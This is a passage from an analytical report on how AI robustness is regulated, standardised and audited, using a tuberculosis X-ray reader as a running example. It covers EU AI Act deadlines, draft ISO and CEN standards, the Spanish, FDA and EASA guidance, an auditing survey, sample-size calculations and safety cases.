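Providers must keep this file for ten years and show it to the authorities on request, but they don't have to publish it, so researchers and customers may never see the test results.

None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment, entered into force six days before that deadline and, according to the National Law Review, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products under Annex I, the date is now 2 August 2028, a year later than before. Systems already on the market by then are generally covered only if their design changes significantly.

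Late standards were one reason for the delay. *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2026), the version of the amendment that the European Parliament approved in June, says that these, along with slow preparations by national authorities, made compliance more burdensome than expected.

### The state of the standards

Following a standard is voluntary, but if a provider complies with a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the corresponding requirements. The European Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. The Commission has requested standards in ten areas, with robustness and cybersecurity as separate items.

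The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC accepted the request in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. Their joint committee first planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in Part 2 of the standard EN 18229, according to a May 2025 entry in *AI trustworthiness framework* by DIN, the German standards body. In December 2025, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), still expected Part 2 to become the basis for assessing robustness.

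The committee has since split the work into separate parts. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project that tracks standards, now lists Part 2 as "Transparency" and accuracy as Part 4 in its *AI trustworthiness framework* entry. Robustness is now Part 5, which DIN lists as a project that began on 4 August 2026. DIN has also listed Part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", with a summary that mentions only transparency, so a provider looking for the robustness rules could easily open the wrong document.

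The committee has 16 months from that start to the December 2027 deadline. In that time it has to write the standard, collect comments and hold votes, and the Commission then has to review the result before listing it. The earlier work on Part 2 should help, but the project missed its first deadline by more than a year, so it could well miss this one too.

According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* entry, a different draft, prEN 18282 on cybersecurity, covers measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, data poisoning and attacks on confidentiality. Splitting the subject between standards matches the Act, but it could leave gaps. For instance, adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean images, so a provider that improves its result under one standard may worsen it under another.

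The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a 31-page overview of existing methods. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it in December 2023 as *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), but adoption alone brings no presumption of conformity. Part 2 (ISO, 2023) explains how to select and apply mathematical proof methods. Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft.

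| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project began in August 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity, including adversarial examples | Draft |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Overview of methods | Published in 2021, adopted in Europe in 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Mathematical proofs | Published in 2023 |
| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 | Statistical methods | Draft; voting closed in April 2026 |

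ISO's members finished voting on the draft of Part 3 (ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3) on 28 April 2026, according to a status entry for the document. StandICT.eu still listed it as a draft in September, and no published edition seems to have appeared since.

### ISO's draft on statistical methods

The ISO (2025) draft of 8 December 2025 is the most specific of these documents about testing, but it may change before publication. ISO uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and the draft uses "shall" for the following duties.

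The organisation must define the domain in which the system will work, specify its robustness objectives, choose thresholds and justify them in writing. It must fix each threshold before the assessment that uses it. If it sets no thresholds when it first plans the system, it must set them during development, taking baseline performance into account. A developer can therefore see how the network performs and then pick a threshold the network will probably meet. The written justification is the main safeguard against this, though its value depends on who reviews it.

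Testers must measure the effect of each perturbation separately where possible, and then of "meaningful" combinations. This is sensible because real images can be dark and blurred at once. Testing every combination is hardly practical. The 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C form 105 pairs, which make 2,625 test conditions when each corruption has five severities. The organisation therefore has to decide which combinations are meaningful, and it could leave out the ones its system handles worst.

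The draft requires testers to judge robustness in each part of the domain against that part's own threshold. Suppose a provider of breast-screening software requires it to flag 80% of cancers on every make of machine. The software in the Swiss study would pass on its overall average but fail on the Philips machine. Testers would catch this failure only if the provider treated each make as a separate part of the domain. The draft requires the provider to justify any division it makes, but does not require a particular one.

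While a system is in use, the organisation must regularly collect data that represent how people actually use it, and test it against the same thresholds as before release. The risk assessment determines how often. A network that keeps learning must pass on both old and new data. These tests may be slow when the correct answers are not known until later, as with cancers that appear years after a screening. The draft also describes tests that don't need correct answers because they only compare outputs before and after a change, but these would miss a network that is consistently wrong.

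The weakest part of the draft is its pass rule, which counts a system as robust if its measured failure rate is below the threshold and doesn't mention a margin of error. A network with no failures in 100 trials would pass a 1% threshold, although by the 3/n rule its true failure rate could be as high as 3%. The draft also permits measuring robustness by the drop in performance under perturbation, but a network that guesses at random would get a perfect result on that measure.

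The clause on adversarial attacks is only two sentences long. It proposes measuring the share of inputs that the network misclassifies at a fixed maximum perturbation, and it lists PGD and an older, single-step attack among the possible methods. It does not require adaptive attacks, several random starts or enough steps. A developer could therefore stop a PGD attack too early, report a high robustness score and still comply with the clause.

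The draft rightly recommends using estimates of the distance to the nearest error, such as those based on a network's steepest slope, only to compare networks, not to declare one robust. It also recommends retesting a network after changes to its numerical precision or software, which addresses some of the differences between the network tested in a laboratory and the one used in a product.

### The Spanish guideline

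AESIA wrote its robustness guideline for companies in Spain's regulatory sandbox, a programme for trying out compliance with the AI Act. The guideline is not binding, but it suggests what a supervisor may expect until the standards are available. It describes a cycle in which the provider sets robustness goals and metrics, plans and runs experiments, interprets the results, and improves the system until it meets the goals.

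The provider also has to write down the minimum acceptable value of each metric, the permitted ranges of inputs, and the hardware on which the results hold. AESIA does not set any of the minimum values. If the system falls below a minimum in use, it must be able to alert a human operator or shut down. Customers should get dashboards that show the robustness metrics, and they have to report faults to the provider. After every retraining or other relevant change, the provider repeats the evaluation and updates the file.

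One of its worked examples is a system that helps the police spot false crime reports. The provider picks equal numbers of true and false reports, randomly replaces 5% of the words in each, and checks how much the system's answers vary. The example has no step to check that each altered report still describes the same event, so a changed answer may be correct.

Other advice in the guideline is also hard to apply. AESIA wants providers to verify both local robustness, around individual inputs, and global robustness, which it defines as a guarantee over all possible inputs. It qualifies this by referring to the state of the art, which for an image classifier is a proof around one photograph at a time. Most of the metrics in its annex, such as the F1 score and the AUC, measure ordinary performance and help assess robustness only if the provider compares them before and after a perturbation.

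A section on certifying robustness suggests licences such as the Hippocratic License. These licences set ethical limits on how people may use software, but they are not evidence that a network works in poor light.

### Medical devices, aviation and NIST

Sector regulators know more about where a system will be used, but their guidance doesn't set general pass marks for robustness either. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI in medical devices. It recommends test data that are independent of the training data and represent the intended patients and clinical settings. It also recommends that manufacturers report performance with confidence intervals, both overall and for relevant groups of patients, and address threats such as data poisoning and inputs designed to cause wrong outputs.

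The FDA judges each device on its own evidence. In separate guidance, it lets manufacturers get planned updates authorized in advance if they specify the tests and acceptance criteria for each change. The manufacturer proposes these criteria too, but an outside reviewer sees them before the product changes, which is not the case for most systems in Annex III of the EU AI Act.

In 2023, NIST published a risk management framework for all kinds of AI, which Tamponi and colleagues note is voluntary. The framework treats robustness as one part of being valid and reliable. NIST asks organisations to measure and document robustness, but deliberately lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. Its taxonomy of attacks, introduced earlier, gives testers a common vocabulary for attacks and defences, but doesn't set a passing threshold either.

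Aviation comes closest to setting a numerical requirement for robustness. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to define the conditions in which a machine-learning system will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, and verify that the trained model stays stable under small input changes and copes with adverse conditions. The paper sets no minimum robust accuracy, but a system on a large aeroplane also falls under existing rules that limit catastrophic failures to about one in a billion flight hours. Engineers have to work out how much of that risk the network may contribute.

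A rate that low is a much stricter requirement than "appropriate", but testing alone can hardly confirm it. Aircraft designers therefore also rely on backups and independent checks, so that one wrong output does not cause an accident. Article 15(4) allows the same approach.

### General or sector-specific standards

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house scientific service, favours a small number of general standards for all AI systems, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary. Tamponi and colleagues, who summarise the JRC's position, grant that general standards are more efficient to develop and maintain. General standards can also cover uses that have no specialised regulator, and they mean that a company selling the same software to banks and hospitals doesn't have to work with two sets of definitions.

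Tamponi and colleagues argue that robustness differs too much between uses for general standards to work. No real system meets ISO's definition, the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", and the definition doesn't specify which circumstances a provider should test. The JRC also wants general standards to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" to guide the choice of tests for a specific use. Tamponi and colleagues consider it hardly feasible for standards to be general and also give that much guidance. They add that the Commission's request to the standards bodies allows for sector rules where relevant, and calls for at least a range of technical options that providers can choose from.

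One proposed compromise would combine a general standard that defines terms and principles with standards for each sector that list the relevant perturbations and suggest how to test for them. Because printed standards go out of date quickly, the standards bodies would also maintain a repository of good practice that providers could add to. The repository would need independent editors, because providers have an interest in proposing tests that their own systems pass.

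Sector standards seem necessary for choosing perturbations, budgets and thresholds. A committee that knows mammography can require separate results for each make of machine, which a general committee would probably not think to do. But much of the vagueness in the current drafts has little to do with sectors. ISO could require every security test to include adaptive attacks and to compare the upper end of the confidence interval, rather than the measured rate, with the threshold. Both rules would work as well for a hiring system as for an X-ray reader.

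## The evidence an auditor needs

A robustness test produces results, such as the share of tuberculosis cases that a program finds in noisy X-rays. An auditor judges whether those results, together with other records, are good enough to support a particular claim. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction and adds that the auditor should state the limits of the conclusion. A developer can run a test correctly and still fail the audit, for example by testing an older version of the program than the one it sells.

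An auditor can check a claim only if it names the system, the behaviour it must maintain and the conditions under which it must maintain it. No result could contradict "Our X-ray reader is robust", so no result can support it either. An auditor could test a more specific claim, such as "Version 4.2 finds at least 90% of tuberculosis cases in adult chest X-rays when scanner noise stays within a stated range".

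### What practitioners want from an audit

Owotogbe and colleagues set out to list what any framework for robustness audits should cover. They searched three academic databases and Google Scholar for work published since January 2019 and found 2,890 records. After reading 606 papers in full and checking their quality, they kept 74. They derived 43 requirements from these papers and grouped them into 16 categories, which include attack testing, data quality, staff training and logs.

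In July and August 2026, practitioners rated each requirement on a five-point scale. Invitations went to 1,720 people found through GitHub and LinkedIn, and 128 usable responses came back. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.2% were in agreement, 12.9% were neutral and 5.9% were in disagreement. The table shows the three requirements with the most agreement and three of those with the least.

| Requirement | Agreement |
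|---|---|
| Audit tools are compatible with the system's existing software | 88.3% |
| Auditors check the quality of the test data | 87.5% |
| The report documents risks, evidence and conclusions | 86.7% |
| The audit includes an independent review | 75.8% |
| Training methods that improve robustness | 73.4% |
| People most exposed to failures get priority in consultations | 71.9% |

Owotogbe and colleagues classed a requirement as strongly supported if its median rating was at least 4 and at least 75% of respondents agreed. The last two requirements in the table did not meet this standard, and independent review met it with one more response than it needed.

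Respondents may have doubted the requirement on training methods because the version in the survey results is to apply them, which is a developer's job. One respondent warned against confusing auditing with engineering, and in the final version auditors only have to assess whether the methods work. Other respondents questioned whether every audit needs dashboards, or robustness checks built into the developer's software for releasing and updating models.

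The 44th requirement addresses a gap that two respondents pointed out. Auditors must identify the outside models, data, software and services that a system depends on, assess what happens if these fail or change, and say how limited access to them weakens the conclusion. Nobody has rated this requirement, because it came out of the survey.

The high agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Respondents did not have to weigh the requirements against each other or against their cost, and few people would object to checking data quality. Only 42 of the 128 had taken part in robustness auditing or assessment, and about four in five had at most three years' experience of it. With 128 responses, a figure of 80% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points in a random sample, and this sample was not random. Deloitte, which sells auditing services, helped fund the research but,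 according to the paper, had no role in designing or analysing it.

Nobody has yet tried Owotogbe and colleagues' 44 requirements in a real audit. They acknowledge that they don't know whether the list makes audits better, or whether two auditors who use it would reach the same conclusion. Their literature search required terms such as "practitioner" and "interview" or "survey", so it probably missed much of the technical work on attacks. None of the requirements explicitly asks for adaptive attacks or confidence intervals, though omitting either can make a robustness result meaningless.

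### The evidence file

The evidence requirements and the lessons of failed robustness tests suggest a file with ten items. The table gives invented entries for the X-ray reader.

| Item | Entry for the X-ray reader |
|---|---|
| System and version | Version 4.2, with its image processing, alarm threshold and hardware |
| Intended conditions | Adult chest X-rays from five named scanner models, with noise up to a measured limit |
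| Claim | Finds at least 90% of tuberculosis cases and flags at most 15% of healthy patients |
| Threat model | No attacker; images travel from scanner to reader on a closed network |
| Acceptance criteria | The 95% confidence bounds must meet both limits; dated before testing |
| Raw results | One line per image, with scanner, noise level, patient group, score and diagnosis |
| Attack effort | None under this threat model; otherwise the attacks, their settings and checks that they work |
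| Confidence intervals | For each limit, overall and by scanner |
| Known failures | Often misses small lesions behind the collarbone |
| Triggers for re-testing | New software, a new scanner model, or noise above the limit |

The version entry has to cover more than the neural network. If an update changes how the software sharpens an image before the network receives it, the old results may no longer apply. Without a full entry, the hospital can't tell whether the results belong to the software it is about to install. This is hardest to tell when the software sends images to another company's model, because that company may change the model without notice. Owotogbe and colleagues suggest a bill of materials, which lists a system's components, including outside models and data sets.

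If the test conditions aren't stated, a hospital may rely on the results when using the system on children or with portable scanners, even though nobody tested those cases. ISO's draft on statistical methods describes two ways to find the relevant conditions. Developers can break down the intended use, for example into types of scanner and levels of noise, or start from failures in the field and work back to their causes. A system that reads X-rays needs both, because a list based only on intended use will miss some of the conditions on a ward.

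A claim about sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software detects, also needs a limit on false alarms, because software that flags every image has a sensitivity of 100% under any amount of noise. If the evidence leaves out the threat model, a buyer may assume that software robust to noise is also robust to tampering.

A developer that sets its acceptance criteria after the test can choose ones the system has already met. A developer can also keep testing versions until one passes. If it tests ten versions, each on its own 500 cases and each with a true sensitivity of exactly 90%, the chance that at least one passes a test for sensitivity above 90% at 95% confidence is about one in three. The file should therefore record every version tested, and an outside party should hold a dated copy of the criteria.

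Raw results let an auditor recalculate the score and look for groups in which the reader does badly. They also show what the developer left out. Suppose the reader finds 465 of 500 cases, a sensitivity of 93%. If the developer had first removed 40 other cases as unreadable, and the hospital would have to diagnose those patients too, the sensitivity is 465 out of 540, or 86%.

When a robustness claim covers attackers, an auditor needs evidence that the attacks could have succeeded. One simple check is to run the same attack on an undefended network. If it fails there, the attack is probably broken. The file should also record the attack's settings and any adaptation to the defence or, for a language model, the number of attempts and the judge's error rates. Without these details, an auditor can't tell whether an attack failed because the system is robust or because the attack was weak.

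A list of known failures saves auditors from rediscovering them and helps doctors see which patients need a second look. Developers have a reason to keep the list short, so the auditor should compare it with complaints and internal test reports. Owotogbe and colleagues want each problem to stay on record until someone resolves or formally accepts it, and they want a new test after any repair.

Without triggers for re-testing, people can keep relying on a result after the system has changed. The outdated thresholds in Google's London breast-screening trial are an example. One survey respondent cautioned against a full reassessment after every minor change, which seems right for a corrected spelling in a menu. Small changes to the software that handles the images are harder to judge, but a short test on a fixed set of X-rays could show whether the full test is necessary.

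### How many cases the X-ray reader needs

Suppose the hospital tests the reader on X-rays from 500 patients with tuberculosis, all with noise at the specified limit, and the reader finds 465 of them. The observed sensitivity, p, is 93%. With n cases, an approximate lower bound at 95% confidence is

lower bound = p − 1.645 · √( p(1 − p)/n )

For 500 cases, the bound is 91.1%, which is above 90%, so the reader passes the sensitivity part of the claim. If the hospital had tested 100 patients and the reader had found 93, the bound would be 88.8% and the reader would fail. That failure would show only that 100 cases are too few to rule out a true sensitivity below 90%.

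The formula gives a slightly high figure when the sample is small or the sensitivity is close to 100%. An exact calculation gives 90.8% for 500 cases and 87.3% for 100, which leads to the same decisions. By the exact method, the reader has to find at least 462 of 500 cases, or 96 of 100. The pass is therefore narrow, and four recording errors among the 465 successes could reverse it.

Good products are also more likely to fail when the sample is small. A reader with a true sensitivity of 93% has about a 73% chance of passing with 500 cases but only a 16% chance with 100.

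Noisy copies of the same X-rays don't count as extra cases, so the developer has to find 500 different patients. Finding 500 cancers would take about 87,000 mammograms at the rate in the Swiss breast-screening data. Developers can collect positive cases from archives instead, but then the auditor has to check that the archived cases are not easier to diagnose than the ones a clinic sees.

Testing each scanner separately requires even larger samples. If the 500 cases are split equally among five scanner models and the reader finds 93 of 100 on each, it passes overall but fails on every scanner. With 500 cases per scanner, a reader whose true sensitivity is 93% on all of them has about a 21% chance of passing all five tests. With 1,000 per scanner, the chance rises to about 82%. A hospital that can't find that many cases should limit its claim to the scanners it has tested on enough cases.

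### When to attack the X-ray reader

Suppose an attack makes the reader miss 279 of the 465 cases it had found. Its sensitivity under attack is then at most 186 out of 500, or 37%. The claim about scanner noise would be unaffected, since it doesn't cover tampering, but any claim of 90% sensitivity under that attack's budget would be false.

Even if the attacks tried are fully disclosed, the results support only a claim about those attacks. An auditor would need a proof to conclude that the network is robust to every change within the perturbation budget.

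An attack test is unnecessary for security if, under the threat model, nobody with a reason to alter an image can do so. The test also adds little when anyone who can alter the image could do the same harm more easily another way. On a closed hospital network, an intruder who can change pixels may also be able to change the written diagnosis. Better access controls would then protect patients more than a robust neural network would. The auditor still has to verify that the hospital network is closed, because the argument fails if a technician can load images from a memory stick.

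The answer changes if patients upload their own X-rays to get a certificate for a job or a visa, because some of them would have a motive to hide the disease and would control the image. Even without an attacker, an attack test may be worth running to search for failures too rare for noise tests to find. But its result then shouldn't decide whether the X-ray reader meets a claim about ordinary noise.

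### What each kind of access lets an auditor check

What an auditor can verify depends on what the developer lets them use or inspect. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares black-box and white-box access with "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents and other information about how a developer built, tested and deployed a system. The table applies this comparison to robustness.

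| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's answers to inputs of the auditor's choice | Accuracy, noise and corruption tests, attacks that need no gradients | Whether the model or a separate filter stopped an attack; why the system failed |
| White-box | The network's parameters, gradients and internal signals | Gradient-based attacks, proofs, causes of some failures | How the developer chose the data and the tests |
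| Documentary | Code, training data, internal test results, deployment details | Whether test images were also in the training data; when the developer set its criteria; known failures | Whether the system behaves as the documents describe |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because it provides concrete evidence about the system under review. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough, partly because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of possible inputs. These positions are compatible. To check the claim about scanner noise, an auditor needs to run the reader on noisy images and see the records behind the test, but has little use for the reader's gradients. The auditor does need white-box access to check a claim that the reader withstands a white-box attacker, since testing with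 weaker attacks would overstate its robustness.

Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the cases in a black-box test can change how the system answers them without fixing the underlying flaw. The auditor should therefore use X-rays that the developer has never had.

White-box access is most useful with documentation. The parameters allow an auditor to run a standard attack, but the code and a description of the defence make it much easier to design an adaptive one. Internal test reports help auditors choose tests the developer has not already run.

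### Independence, cost and secrecy

The record of broken defences for image classifiers is a good argument for outside testing. A company that sells software that reads X-rays also has a commercial reason to stop testing once it has a good result.

Outside auditors don't necessarily run better tests. Owotogbe and colleagues note that internal auditors may know the system in more detail. An external firm that the developer chose and pays may also be reluctant to risk losing a client. The researchers recommend that the audit report state who selected and paid the auditor, and whether the auditor had helped to build the system. The developer could sensibly run the large, expensive tests and have an outsider repeat a sample of them on new images, without telling the developer in advance which tests will be repeated.

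Cost is a fair objection, particularly for small companies. Several survey respondents wanted the depth of an audit to depend on risk, and one warned against overburdening low-risk systems. A program that sorts holiday photographs probably does not need 500 expert-checked images per camera. When money or time limits the tests for a high-risk system, Owotogbe and colleagues recommend limiting the conclusion to what the auditor assessed. The developer then pays for a smaller audit that supports a narrower claim, which seems better for patients than a broad claim with little evidence.

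Secrecy is a more difficult objection to white-box access, because a leak could hand a company's main asset to a competitor or help attackers. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of protection:

- Auditors can run tests remotely on the developer's computers without being able to copy the parameters. In one version, they develop their tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one.
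- They can work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in person, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.
- Contracts and laws can impose confidentiality and forbid conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors.

Remote access is the least intrusive of these, but Casper and colleagues call its design an open research problem. Some combinations of internal signals would let an auditor reconstruct the parameters, so developers and auditors need a way to settle disputes about particular requests. Casper and colleagues also point out that AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers, who may leak more know-how than auditors would.

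Developers may also refuse access for less respectable reasons, such as fear of bad publicity or lawsuits. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as checking inputs and outputs. That is roughly right for noise tests, but wrong for adaptive attacks and for finding out whether the test images were in the training data.

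### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Engineers use them for railways and nuclear plants, among other things. For the X-ray reader, the top claim might be that using it does not cause the hospital to miss more tuberculosis than it does now. This could depend on five supporting claims:

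1. Noise on the hospital's scanners stays within the specified range, as measurements on each scanner show.
2. Within that range, the reader finds at least 90% of cases, as the test on 500 patients shows.
3. The hospital has installed the version that passed the test.
4. When noise exceeds the range, the system detects this and sends the image to a radiologist.
5. Radiologists find enough of the cases that the reader misses or refuses.

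The noise test supports only the second claim. If nobody has measured the scanners, a larger test of the reader won't strengthen the argument, and the hospital would do better to spend the money measuring them.

The uncertainty also adds up. If each of the five claims has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25%. A safety case can therefore look well supported at every step and still be rather weak overall, unless some claims can be false without causing harm. An auditor should ask which claims, if any, meet that condition.

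Safety cases are also prone to bias. The person who writes one usually wants the system approved, and it is easy to collect evidence for a conclusion everyone hopes to reach. A reviewer assigned to look for missing conditions and contrary results can reduce this bias, starting with the list of known failures.

### Safeguards also need testing

Monitoring, human review and refusal to answer can make a weak model acceptable, but only if they work. Under ISO's draft, an organisation can achieve robustness this way, and the assessment can then focus on whether the system detects a problem and hands control to an operator.

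Suppose 2% of images are too noisy, and a detector catches 80% of them but also rejects 3% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 images, the detector sends 16 noisy ones to a radiologist and misses 4. It also rejects about 29 good images, so nearly two-thirds of its alarms are false. Staff may start to ignore the alarms, which a test of the detector alone would not reveal.

Refusals can also inflate a model's score. Suppose the model refuses 50 of the 500 positive cases and finds 432 of the remaining 450. Its sensitivity on the images it accepts is 96%, but it has found only 86.4% of all positive cases. If radiologists find 40 of the 50 refused cases, the total rises to 94.4%. If the refused images instead sit in a queue for weeks, the refusals mainly hide the model's failure to read them. An attacker might also make the model refuse so many images that the hospital can't keep up.

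Human review is easy to overestimate because people and software may miss the same cases. If the software misses 7% of cases and radiologists working alone miss 10%, both would miss 0.7% if their errors were independent. But faint lesions are hard for everyone, and a radiologist may look less carefully when the software reports a clear image. If radiologists miss half of the cases that the software missed, both miss 3.5%, five times as many. One respondent to the survey by Owotogbe and colleagues warned of reviewers who rubber-stamp the output. The hospital therefore has to test radiologists and software together, on a set that includes the software's known failures. Schwerdtner and colleagues take a similar view of models that only advise people, and propose counting the harm from the worse decisions that result from a faulty analysis.

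Monitoring can find some problems quickly without waiting for a diagnosis. In the Swiss breast-screening data, about 100 mammograms each from the Siemens and Philips machines would usually have been enough to reveal that the software flagged far fewer on the Philips machine. The two groups of women may differ, so someone has to investigate before concluding that the software is missing cancers. To test the monitor itself, the hospital can secretly feed it a batch of noisy images and measure how long a person takes to respond.
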